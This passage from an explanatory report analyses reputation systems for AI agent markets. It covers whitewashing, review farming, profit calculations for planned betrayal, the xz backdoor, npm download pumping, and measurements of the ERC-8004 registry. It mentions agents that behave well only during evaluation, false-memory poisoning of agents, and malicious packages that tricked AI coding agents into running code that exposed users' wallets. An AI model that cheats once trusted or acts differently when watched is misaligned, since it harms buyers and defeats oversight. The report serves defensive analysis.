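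Using different models helps only somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated that 17 models for interpreting images and text together had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. The travel company caps the weight of outside reports to defend against forgers, but shared errors are a reason to discount honest reports too.

### The argument that agents cannot carry a reputation

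Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go further and conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They start from the fact that reputation both informs buyers and disciplines sellers, who behave well because a bad rating will hurt them later. They list eight conditions for this discipline to work. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened, act where others can observe it, care about punishment and stand to lose something by starting afresh. Others must also learn from seeing it punished.

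People roughly meet these conditions because each has a single body that nobody can copy or replace. Hu and colleagues argue that agents differ in four ways:

- An agent is an assembly of parts, and its operator can replace any of them without changing its name.
- Its character comes from training and a prompt, and a new prompt can produce a different one.
- It doesn't learn lastingly from consequences, because its model stays fixed while it works, and others can erase or alter its external memory. They cite an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success simply by sending queries.
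- Copies and replacements cost almost nothing.

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct identities. Hu and colleagues compare an agent's rating to a credit score for such a person, and note that courts have never settled which identity should be held responsible for which acts. They think punishing an agent achieves even less. An instance that reads in its context that it was punished may apologize convincingly, but it loses the lesson when its context resets.

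Three kinds of laundering exploit the loose link between an agent's name and the system behind it. In config-swap laundering, the operator keeps a well-rated name but changes the model, prompt or tools. In clean-slate laundering, also called *whitewashing*, the operator drops a name with a bad record and starts again under a new one. In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and benefits from its resemblance to the original.

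Their alternative is to constrain agents before they act. A cryptographic link would bind each identity to its configuration, so any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. Monitors would compare the agent's actions with its declared behaviour while it works. If the agent deviates, the protocol would automatically restrict, quarantine or stop it.

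### What the argument leaves standing

The case is persuasive against scores attached to an address but much weaker against scores attached to an accountable operator. If the translation agent fails, the business that runs it loses sales and has a reason to fix or replace its instances, even though the instances themselves feel no loss. Hu and colleagues concede that today's identifiable operators can bear consequences. They also explain that corporate reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees have something to lose, which is equally true of the people behind an agent.

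They reply that accountability will fade as agents hire other agents through long chains and some agents run with no owner. That may happen, but buyers can refuse to pay ownerless agents in advance and still consider the records of known businesses. A more immediate problem is that, as Hodge noted, buyers often can't verify who the operator is.

Scores can also still be used as advice, because an advisory score needs to predict something but doesn't need to deter anyone. Hu and colleagues object that a score can be systematically misleading, because an agent may behave well only during evaluation. They warn that buyers then entrust more to highly rated agents. The limits in the advisory rule directly address that harm.

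However, the local record also has a weakness, because the travel company's own observations go out of date just as the registry's do. After ten good jobs, the company will advance the translation agent $60, even if a different model does the eleventh. The $60 still limits the loss, but it no longer reflects tested performance once the operator has changed the configuration. If the company learns of a major change, it should lower the advance to $20 until it has seen new work.

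The proposed alternative also relies on reputation, since resetting the record on every change assumes that a fixed configuration can earn a record worth resetting. Memory changes after almost every job, so applying the rule literally would erase the record before it could accumulate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem of granularity. Binding would show the booking agent which software it is dealing with, and monitoring could catch an attempt to email the medical notes, but neither would show whether the Portuguese is good.

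### Competence in one kind of work

Even an agent that never changes can have a misleading score if it earned the score on a different kind of work from what a client needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, which automated tests confirmed. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, and 30 security audits, at 85%, which experts checked by hand. A single overall score would favour the first agent, although finding a known bug and spotting an unknown vulnerability are different skills.

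The proposed system, AgentReputation, keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Every completed task produces a record of the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The system ranks checks by how informative they are and how hard they are to fool. Inspecting code with an automated tool ranks below running tests, and review by experts who try to break the code ranks highest. A card gives more weight to recent and strongly checked results. In the example, the system ignores both agents' debugging cards. Even if the first agent has also passed ten security audits, the second ranks higher, because only automated scanners checked those audits.

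A policy engine then uses the cards to rank agents and decide what data and tools they may access and how closely to check their work. It can also require collateral, which an agent forfeits if it performs poorly. Separate layers handle the tasks, the scoring and the storage, so designers can change one without rebuilding the others. Most of the evidence stays off the blockchain, which holds only cryptographic proofs that nobody has altered the evidence.

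The design is still an untested concept. Dividing a record by type of work leaves less evidence on each card, and an agent becomes a newcomer again whenever it takes up a new kind of job. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, sandboxed tasks or demonstration jobs for newcomers, but don't settle which works best. A task record also has no field for the agent's configuration, so an agent would keep its card even after its model changed. And because the engine grants reputable agents more access to data, the travel company would need its own consent limit to keep the medical notes private.

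Cards do not stop an agent from choosing easy jobs within a category. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. As one remedy, it describes a credential for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents, signed by an issuer that buyers trust.

### Why newcomers pay when names are free

Whitewashing is older than AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied it with a game in which many players meet in random pairs each period. If both players cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. At the end of each period, new players replace a share α of the existing ones. Everyone can see each name's history, but a player can freely take a new name and then looks exactly like a new arrival.

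When names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period, which removes the incentive to cheat. But if players can freely change names, a cheater can return as a newcomer. Players could in theory deter cheating by all refusing to cooperate after a single instance of it, but then one mistyped command or malicious player would ruin the whole market.

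What does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes cheat it in return. With 10% turnover per period, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet in about 58% of periods. The average payoffs, ignoring mistakes, are then:

| | Payoff per period |
|---|---|
| Newcomer, in its first period | −0.05 |
| Established player | 1.06 |
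| Average over all players | 0.947 |
| Average if names were permanent | 1 |

An established player that cheats another gains 1 immediately. If it is still in the market next period, which has a probability of 0.9, it starts again as a newcomer and loses the difference of 1.11. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, just enough to cancel the gain.

With turnover α, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), which falls to 0.889 if turnover rises to 20%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does significantly better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers lose out because nobody can tell them apart from cheats. The loss is small over a long stay, but it comes at the start, so a newcomer that leaves after one period does slightly worse on average than if it had stayed away.

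The travel company's $20 limit on strangers is a form of dues, and a wasteful one under this model. When an established player cheats a newcomer, it gains part of what the newcomer loses, whereas a low limit prevents some trade altogether. Friedman and Resnick note that slow starts with small stakes are less efficient for this reason. A new translation agent could instead offer its first jobs at a discount, but that works only if the buyer pays on delivery, since a cheat can offer any price for work it never intends to do.

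The model also assumes easier conditions than those in a real registry. Its public history is truthful and each player has only one name at a time, whereas an operator can run agents under many names at once and have them praise each other.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to attach the record to an accountable operator, such as a registered company, so that a new agent name doesn't erase the old record. Zhang and colleagues' *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* proposes cryptographically binding the responsible user and the agent's code to a blockchain identity that is held accountable for the agent's conduct. This would help with both whitewashing and undisclosed changes to the code. But it would reduce privacy, since a public link to the operator lets competitors and others trace its business across markets. Identity checks can also shut out hobbyists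 and people without documents that the checker accepts. And knowing the company's name gives a buyer little recourse if no court will enforce a claim against the company.

An entry fee makes participants pay for each new name while letting them stay anonymous, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with a rich group that minds losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poor group does. With 10% turnover, a rich player that cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of staying and having to pay another fee. The fee must be at least about 111 to deter that player, but a poor player can expect to gain only about 10 over its whole stay. A refundable deposit is easier on honest players with enough cash, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

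Friedman and Resnick prefer a credential that each person can obtain only once for a given market. An issuer checks the applicant's real identity, then uses a blind signature to sign a new pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the hidden letter. Other players can verify the signature, and the issuer knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one. The issuer could still guess by watching which pseudonym appears next, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. A cheat can't return with a second credential, so honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first.

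*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar compromise between real names and disposable accounts for online discussion. The system needs an issuer that can recognise every applicant, which limits entry much as an operator check does. An honest operator that loses its key may also be unable to replace its one credential. In an agent market, the credential would have to belong to the operator, because issuing one to every agent would make new names easy to get again.

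Making identities non-transferable is meant to stop owners from selling a good score. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, blocks every transfer of an agent's token, so its owner can't sell it to a successor that didn't earn the reputation. The owner can still hand over the private key or sell the whole company. A ban also penalises legitimate sales, because a competent buyer of the translation business would have to start without its record. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which being able to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well until they leave the business. An operator that is about to close and can't sell its name has less to lose by cheating its last customers.

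A milder option is to let trust expire. Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, a proposal for recording trust between named agents, acknowledges that the new owner of a name inherits the trust others placed in it, and uses short expiry dates to limit the risk. Buyers then have to renew their endorsements even when nothing has changed. Hu and colleagues reject non-transferable tokens as a complete solution because an operator can keep the same token, key and legal name while replacing the model behind them.

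## How reputation is farmed and when it pays

An operator that replaces the model behind a well-rated name exploits a record that was accurate when buyers wrote it. Reputation farmers plan to exploit the record before they build it, and they build it with either false reports or real work. An investigator might expose false reports, but can't expose reports of real work because they are true.

### False reports

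The operator of the translation agent could post all 41 reviews itself through Sybil identities. It could also join a rating ring, in which several operators praise each other's agents, or buy reviews from a vendor. If a registry accepts reviews only from paying customers, the operator can pay itself from a second wallet.

| Method | Cost to the operator | What the score records | What the score leaves out |
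|---|---|---|---|
| Rating itself through other identities | Fees for registering and posting | Praise from many addresses | One party controls them all |
| Rating ring | Fees, plus praise for the other members | Praise from agents with different owners | The owners agreed on it beforehand |
| Bought reviews | The vendor's price | Praise from outside accounts | The reviewers never used the service |
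| Payments to itself | Network fees, since the money comes back | Sales, or reviews with proof of payment | Buyer and seller are the same party |

Reputation can be cheap to farm. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, cite prices as low as ten cents for a star on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing program code, where users star projects they like. In an experiment, they bought 50 stars for each of 25 projects and found that all the stars came from accounts opened around the same date, a pattern that the total number of stars doesn't show.

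Some popularity figures can rise without fake reviewers. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, displays each package's download count. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, the count includes every time npm's servers successfully send out the package file, even to mirrors and to robots that download every package for analysis. A package can also display another project's popularity as its own. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of attack patterns, cites a 2022 report that npm and two similar services did not check whether the GitHub project a package named was its own. A malicious package could therefore appear with a famous project's GitHub stars.

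### Real work with a planned betrayal

The other way to farm a score is to earn it, for example by completing a few hundred one-cent jobs before a $60 one. Customers' payments cover at least part of the operator's computing and other costs. The score reflects several hundred satisfied customers, but not the operator's plan for the $60 job or, in many systems, how small and easy the earlier jobs were.

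If the system gives large jobs more weight, the operator has to do some of them honestly to build a reputation, which costs more but also earns more. No weighting can reveal a plan to cheat later, because an agent that intends to cheat next month can have the same record today as one that never will.

Some reputation farmers only appear to do useful work. In 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation warned about GitHub users who inflated their status through activity on issues and code proposals that were already closed (Gooding, 2024, *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*). This activity adds to an account's visible history without helping the project.

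### The profit condition

In the larger travel company's rule, a good score lets a stranger start with an advance of $20 instead of $5. To a cheat, the score is therefore worth an extra $15 at each company that uses such a rule. Call this extra exposure Δ, the number of relying parties N, and the cost of building the score F. Farming pays when

N × Δ > F

If the operator spends $300 on fake reviews and on making its history look plausible, it breaks even at 20 relying parties and profits from any beyond that.

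| Relying parties cheated | Extra money from the score | Profit after the $300 | Total taken from buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | −$150 | $200 |
| 20 | $300 | $0 | $400 |
| 100 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $15,000 | $14,700 | $20,000 |

The last column is larger because it includes the $5 per buyer that the operator could have taken with no score at all.

In the bottom row, every company's limit kept its loss to $20 or less, yet together the companies lost $20,000. A small limit at each relying party doesn't limit the total loss, and it leaves each victim with little reason to investigate. Lowering the limits further is not much of a solution. To make farming unprofitable against 1,000 buyers, the companies would have to reduce the score's effect from $15 to less than 30 cents, and they might as well ignore a score with so little effect. Capping the total requires something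 that connects the buyers' separate decisions, such as the payment limits along chains of trusted contacts described in a later section.

The calculation assumes that the operator can use the score N times before warnings spread. If it cheats one new buyer every ten minutes, it recovers its $300 in 200 minutes. If warnings take a full day, it reaches 144 buyers and makes a profit of $1,860. A human fraudster might struggle to keep up that pace, but software running as hundreds of instances could take all 144 advances in the same minute, so even fast warnings, which limit what a slow cheat can take, would come too late.

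F may also be far below $300. At the 5.5 cents that Zhang and colleagues cite for a top-rated review, one victim is enough. If the first round is profitable, the next is too, because the operator can abandon the name and pay F again for a new one.

### When betrayal beats honest work

For an agent that earns its score through real work, F can be negative. If it made a $1 profit on each of 41 honest jobs, it is $41 ahead before it cheats anyone. Its only financial reason not to cheat is the honest income it would give up.

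Suppose each honest job brings $1 of profit and the agent values each future job at 95% of the one before. This discount factor of 0.95 can reflect impatience, the chance that the buyer won't return, or both. An honest future, counting the present job, is then worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = $20

An agent that cares only about money gains by cheating a buyer who advances it more than $20, even if that buyer never deals with it again. This calculation doesn't use an outside score, so it also applies to a purely local record.

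The larger travel company's rule makes the problem worse. It advances a well-rated stranger $20 at first and adds $4 for each good job, so after one job the advance is worth more than future honest work, though a patient cheat would wait for a larger advance.

| Honest jobs before cheating | Advance the agent then takes | Value of the whole plan at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $24 | $23.80 |
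| 10 | $60 | $43.95 |
| 20 | $100 | $48.68 |
| 50 | $220 | $35.39 |
| Never cheats | – | $20.00 |

The best plan is to cheat after 19 or 20 good jobs, assuming the buyer then has a job large enough to use the whole limit. Even an operator that meant to be honest from the start will have to choose whether to cheat when the limit reaches $100.

The company could stop raising the limit just below $20, but it would then lose most of the benefit of working with a proven supplier. It may not need to stop there, because profits usually grow with the size of the job. If the agent earns 10% on each job and expects a steady supply of $60 jobs, its future profits from honest work are worth $6 / 0.05, or $120, twice the $60 it could steal. At a 5% margin, the two amounts are equal. Large advances are therefore less dangerous in a steady relationship than they look in the table. The danger is greatest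 when one job is much larger than any the agent can expect afterwards, or when its operator is about to close and has no future sales to lose.

Shared warnings also deter an agent from cheating its buyers one at a time, but they do much less to deter it from cheating them all at once. If the agent serves ten buyers and cheating one would lose it all ten, it risks $200 of future profit instead of $20. But if it cheats all ten together, it collects ten advances for the same $200 loss, so cheating pays whenever each advance exceeds $20, just as it would without shared warnings.

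Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated only when a future reputation made it worthwhile, which suggests that some language-model agents might make such calculations. Even if they don't, an operator can do the arithmetic and instruct its agents accordingly.

### Strategic cheats in simulated markets

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested schemes of this kind against five published trust systems. They built sellers that cheated on purpose, whereas researchers had usually tested such systems against sellers that cheated at random.

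Each simulated market had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the scheme under test. Buyers paid first and found out only 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. Honest sellers kept 25% of the price as profit. A seller that cheated shipped nothing and kept the full price, so it made as much profit from one sale as an honest seller made from four.

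The buyers in one market relied only on their own experience. In others they used the Beta system, TRAVOS, or a method by Yu and Singh in which a buyer asks neighbours when its own experience is too limited. Under the fifth system, Basic Trunits, a seller needs enough "trust units" to back each sale, and the market operator holds them until the buyer reports. The seller then gets them back with some extra if it was honest, or loses them if it cheated.

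The figures below are the average cheat's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days. A figure above 100 means cheating paid better than honesty.

| Scheme | Own experience only | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random, half the time | 122 | 63 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, take a new name | 139 | 59 | 74 | 270 | 101 |
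| Honest on small sales, cheat on large ones | 146 | 126 | 225 | 200 | 35 |
| Always cheat, changing names | 5,573 | 229 | 310 | 263 | 292 |
| All three planned cheating schemes at once | 6,765 | 288 | 613 | 723 | 578 |

Every system that used more than a buyer's own experience made honesty the better choice against random cheats, but all five systems failed against planned cheating. The planned cheats did not know which system the buyers used. They opened separate accounts for each scheme and made their money from the successful ones.

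Building a good record and then cheating failed against Beta and TRAVOS, because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to a newcomer. Cheating from the first day worked better because the cheats advertised every product, including ones they could not supply. With so many false offers on the market, buyers rarely found an honest seller to return to.

Sellers could gain even without cheating buyers. Those who offered the same goods through many accounts took more of the sales and earned three to five times an honest seller's profit. If nine of ten equally rated offers come from one seller, a buyer choosing among them at random picks that seller 90% of the time.

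Buyers who used only their own experience did worst in most of the tests, because they seldom met the same seller twice and had to discover each cheat for themselves. TRAVOS did worse than Beta against sellers that were honest on small sales. One likely reason, according to Kerr and Cohen, is that a TRAVOS buyer with enough experience of a seller stops asking others, and so misses their warnings when the seller begins to cheat. Outside warnings are therefore still worth reading after the travel company has built up a long record of its own.

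Every buyer shared honest reports with every other buyer, which favoured the reputation systems. But two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, and buyers chose the best-rated offer with no limit on what they paid in advance, which favoured the cheats. A $20 limit would have blocked the largest thefts by sellers that were honest only on small sales, but it would have done less against sellers that kept returning under new names.

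Weighting by sale value also helped. Under Basic Trunits, a small sale earned little trust, so the small-sales scheme made 35% of the profit of honest selling. Basic Trunits did badly against name changes because it gave every new seller some trust units to start with.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can exploit four families of trust models indefinitely by choosing a suitable cycle of good service and cheating. No single fixed cycle can do this to a fifth model, AER, in part because each return to a given level of trust takes more good behaviour than the last. An agent that adapts its cycle as it goes might still exploit AER, since the result covers only fixed cycles.

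### Why a good record loses its force

In Kerr and Cohen's markets, buyers eventually learned whether a seller had delivered. Many services are harder to judge. The booking agent can't always tell a careless translation from a good one, and even a careful translator sometimes gets a complaint. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) showed that under such conditions a strategic seller cannot keep a reputation for honesty forever.

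In the main example, one long-lived seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. The seller can work honestly or cheat, and the buyer can trust it or stay guarded.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer stays guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Seller works honestly | Seller 2, buyer 3 | Seller 0, buyer 2 |
| Seller cheats | Seller 3, buyer 0 | Seller 1, buyer 1 |

Cheating earns the seller 1 more whatever the buyer does, so in a single meeting the seller cheats and the buyer stays guarded. Over many meetings, buyers see only a public signal, such as a rating, which is good more often after honest work. They also believe there is a small chance that the seller is a type that always works honestly. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine had already shown that this belief lets a patient seller earn an average of nearly 2 by imitating the honest type.

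Cripps and colleagues proved that the benefit is temporary. If a strategic seller always worked honestly and buyers expected this, they would learn nothing from a bad rating, because strategic and honest sellers would get bad ratings equally often. Bad ratings would then have no consequences, so the strategic seller may as well cheat. In equilibrium, it therefore cheats at least some of the time. Its ratings then differ slightly from those of an honest seller, and over a long enough period buyers become practically certain which type they face.

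This can be slow. Suppose honest jobs get a good rating 90% of the time and bad jobs 30% of the time. Buyers are 99% sure that the translation agent always works honestly, and the only other possibility is that it cheats on one job in ten. A single bad rating lowers their confidence from 99% to 98.4%. On average, it takes about 270 jobs for their confidence to fall to 50%, and by then the agent has cheated about 27 times. If all buyers pool their ratings, a busy agent may reach 270 jobs in a day. A company that used only its own record would have to commission all 270 jobs itself.

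The proof depends on imperfect monitoring. If buyers could see exactly what the seller did, one act of cheating would expose it and end their trust, and that threat could keep it honest permanently. Even with imperfect monitoring, some honesty can survive after buyers know that they face a strategic seller, because they can still punish bad ratings by staying guarded. With the 90% and 30% above, a patient seller can then earn anything from 1 to about 1.83 per period, depending on which equilibrium the players reach.

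In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), the same economists studied long relationships in which the reputation is private, which is closer to the travel company's local record. They had suggested in the earlier paper that a lasting reputation requires a continuing source of uncertainty, such as the possibility that the seller's type will change. AI agents involve plenty of uncertainty, since an operator can replace the model at any time. This gives a relying party another reason to cap the weight of old evidence. Without a cap, an agent can exploit a record so long that one more bad job barely changes it.

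### Contributions to open-source projects

The best-known case of someone doing real work for a project and then betraying it is the xz Utils backdoor, which hasn't been shown to involve AI agents. xz Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. Other accounts, which many investigators believe were fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer. In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on affected servers. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found it that March after noticing that logins took half a second too long.

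The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few of the stable versions that most servers run, and no confirmed break-in is known. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. The attacker combined both kinds of farming, doing two years of real work and apparently using false identities to speed up the promotion. In the profit condition, F was very high, but N would have been a large part of the world's servers.

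AI agents could lower F for such a plan, since one operator can run many contributors at once. A case from February 2026 shows the first half of the process, though not necessarily the intention. According to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, the security company Socket examined an AI-run account called Kai Gritun, which contributed code to open-source projects and advertised paid help with OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents. Socket considered this a sign that the account was deliberately generating activity to look trustworthy, and called the tactic reputation farming.

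An agent made these contributions, but they don't show who directed it or how closely. The code was not malicious and did no harm. It passed human review, and Socket said that the projects had improved technically. Human freelancers also contribute to well-known projects to attract customers, so the account may only have been advertising. Socket therefore uses "reputation farming" more broadly than a definition that requires a plan to exploit the trust. The case does show that an agent can get code accepted into human-run projects, which is the step that took Jia Tan years.

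### Inflated downloads

Package registries offer clearer cases of farmed scores followed by an attack. *Download pumping*, from the security company Tenable, describes an npm package called ambar-src. The attackers first filled it with harmless utility code and uploaded 428 versions in two hours. Mirrors and security scanners automatically download each new version, so the download count passed 30,000 within three days. The attackers then uploaded a malicious version. In total they published 724 versions and reached about 50,000 downloads, and the long release history made the project look well maintained.

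Tenable repeated the trick with harmless test packages. Each new version drew about 136 automatic downloads, or 158 if the package contained an installation script that changed every time. Security scanners examine such scripts more closely, so a package that looked suspicious to them got more downloads and appeared more popular. Tenable also used an older, simpler method, requesting one file repeatedly from an office laptop, and added about 17,000 downloads in an hour.

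Tenable attributes the campaign to attackers and doesn't describe an AI agent among them. The 50,000 downloads don't measure the harm, because nearly all of them may have come from machines that never ran the code. *Russian hackers manipulate npm to make realistic packages* describes a similar case from 2025, in which McCarty found ten packages of Windows malware whose download counts had been pushed into the millions. He attributed them to Russian attackers.

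The recommended defence is to wait three or four days before installing any new package or version, since security companies usually find malicious ones within about two days. In the profit condition, waiting reduces N because warnings arrive before most users act. Waiting works for packages because security companies can scan them without being customers. It would work less well for translation, where somebody has to pay an agent before anyone can discover that it keeps the money.

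Sometimes a farmer can profit from a score without deceiving a buyer, because a reward scheme pays for the activity directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that the software company Sonatype classed 56% of the malicious packages it found in 2025 as "repository abuse". That category includes spam and the harvesting of TEA tokens, a cryptocurrency intended to reward open-source developers.

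### Whether farmed scores persuade anyone

A farmed score is profitable only if someone acts on it. Shen and colleagues tested this with 622 newly listed Python packages. They raised the median number of GitHub stars from zero to about 20 for 75 packages and to about 69 for another 25. Over the next five months, neither group gained detectably more human downloads than the packages they left alone. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of some packages from about 20 to 100, again with no detectable effect.

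If Δ is close to zero, farming loses money even at ten cents a star. But 69 stars is a modest number, and the study was too small to detect a slight effect. An attacker may need only one careless company to install the malware. Developers can read the documentation and the code, and they know that people sell stars. Shen and colleagues warn that the danger may be greater where AI agents choose packages with less scrutiny.

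There is some reason to share that concern. *How to Ruin All of Package Management* (2025) argues that AI coding assistants learn from data that includes stars and download counts, so a package with farmed figures looks popular to them too, but it offers no measurements of this effect. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that malicious packages from the hacking group Famous Chollima have deceived AI coding agents more often than people. In one case, a developer's project for an automated cryptocurrency trader included such a package. The trading agent ran the malicious code, which gave the attackers access to its user's wallets. People directed the attack, and AI tools helped to write the packages. The group used several methods of deception, so the case doesn't show how much farmed popularity contributed.

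Attackers can also steal a reputation instead of building one. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports on a study by Databricks, a data and AI company, of about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the recorded downloads. Download counts are an unreliable measure of harm, for the reasons above, but the gap is so wide that a hijacked package with real users probably reaches many more victims than a new one with farmed figures. The equivalent in an agent market is stealing the key to a well-rated listing. The thief gets the rating without doing any honest work, and the original operator is left with the bad reviews.

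## Measurements of a working agent registry

The price of 5.5 cents for a forged review in the earlier examples comes from a real registry, ERC-8004. It went live on several blockchains early in 2026, and Xiong and colleagues collected the registrations and reviews on three of them up to 13 May. Because blockchain records are public, the researchers could see which address posted each review, what the review contained, and which wallet first sent the reviewer money.

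### How ERC-8004 works

The standard describes three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Each is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain.

An operator joins by creating a token in the identity registry. The token's number becomes the agent's identifier, and the token can point to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where others can reach and pay it. The operator can add the file later, or not at all. According to Ethereum's text of the standard, a genuine link between token and file doesn't guarantee that the advertised skills work or are harmless.

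Reviews go into the reputation registry. A feedback record contains:

- the agent's identifier and the reviewer's address
- a value, stored as a whole number plus a number of decimal places
- up to two tags, which are labels that the reviewer can make up
- optionally, a link to a file with details such as a proof of payment or a task number.

A score of 96 is recorded as the value 96 with no decimal places. The value can also be negative or as large as 10³⁸. Only the address that posted a record can revoke it, though anyone can attach a response, for example to show that the agent gave a refund.

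According to QuickNode (2026), any wallet can submit feedback on an agent except the agent's owner or an operator the owner has approved. The reviewer doesn't have to register, leave a deposit or show that it ever dealt with the agent.

Earlier drafts were stricter. In the first, by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback, and the rating was stored in a file outside the blockchain. Ethereum's later text kept the authorisation, moved the rating onto the blockchain and required a score from 0 to 100. The deployed version has neither the authorisation nor the 0–100 range. An agent can therefore no longer block a dissatisfied customer's review by withholding authorisation or letting it expire, but competitors can also post bad reviews without the agent's authorisation. Neither arrangement stops an operator from praising its own agent through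 a second wallet.

The validation registry is for stronger evidence than reviews. An agent asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator replies with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof of how the agent produced the result. The agent chooses the validator, so a buyer still has to decide whether to trust the validator. The standard leaves payment and punishment of validators to other systems. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists contracts only for identity and reputation. In practice, buyers have had only reviews to rely on.

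### What the standard leaves to others

A buyer's software requests a summary for an agent by supplying a list of reviewers and, optionally, a tag. The contract returns the number of matching records and their average. The registry doesn't store an overall score for the agent.

This design is deliberate. Ethereum's standard warns that averages over all reviewers are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and that authorising reviewers only partly prevents them. It says that the protocol's contribution is to make feedback public in a common format, and that other organisations are expected to build systems that rate the reviewers. The deployed contract also requires each request to list at least one reviewer address, a rule that Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a developer kit, repeats. But the registry also supplies the full list of an agent's reviewers, so a careless developer can satisfy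 the rule by pasting that list into the request.

The authors never recommended the unfiltered average, so showing that it is unsafe is only part of the task. A harder test is whether a careful buyer could get a useful score from the records.

### The registry in May 2026

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
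| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

The three chains had 173,473 registrations and 155,300 feedback records. Ethereum held only 2% of the feedback, so its figures alone are weak evidence about the whole registry. Xiong and colleagues chose the three busiest chains, but others also run ERC-8004. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* gives an undated count of about 194,000 feedback records on more than 23 chains. Jin and colleagues' August count was more than three times the study's total, although the two counts may not cover the same chains. The study therefore describes the registry's first months, and the quality of later feedback may differ.

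Most registrations were placeholders. The link to a registration file was missing for 53% of agents on Ethereum and 37% on Base. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had valid files, but many of the files were copies. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", was used for 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain.

A placeholder isn't necessarily fraudulent. An operator may reserve an identity before its agent is ready, and platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. But the number of registrations is still far higher than the number of agents a buyer could hire.

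### Values on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average of these records must meet to be a usable trust score. The values must be comparable, a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average at will, each record must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it gains. They found that the deployed registry met none of these conditions.

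The values reviewers record are not comparable because the standard allows almost any quantity. In examples from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 560 can mean a response time of 560 milliseconds or revenue of $560. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 were revenue figures. Averaging revenue figures with customer ratings produces a meaningless number.

A buyer can restrict the average to one tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. Of the 19 records tagged "review" on Ethereum, half had a value of 4 or less, while a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100. If one reviewer of each kind gives an agent full marks, its average is 52.5. The SATI guide suggests storing one star as 20 and two stars as 40, which would put star ratings on the 100-point scale, but the registry doesn't enforce this.

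Agents registered on several chains had scores that showed no significant correlation between chains, as one would expect if reviewers were measuring different things. This is probably the easiest of the four problems for a careful buyer to solve, since the buyer can choose reviewers whose scale it knows.

### How one review can set the average

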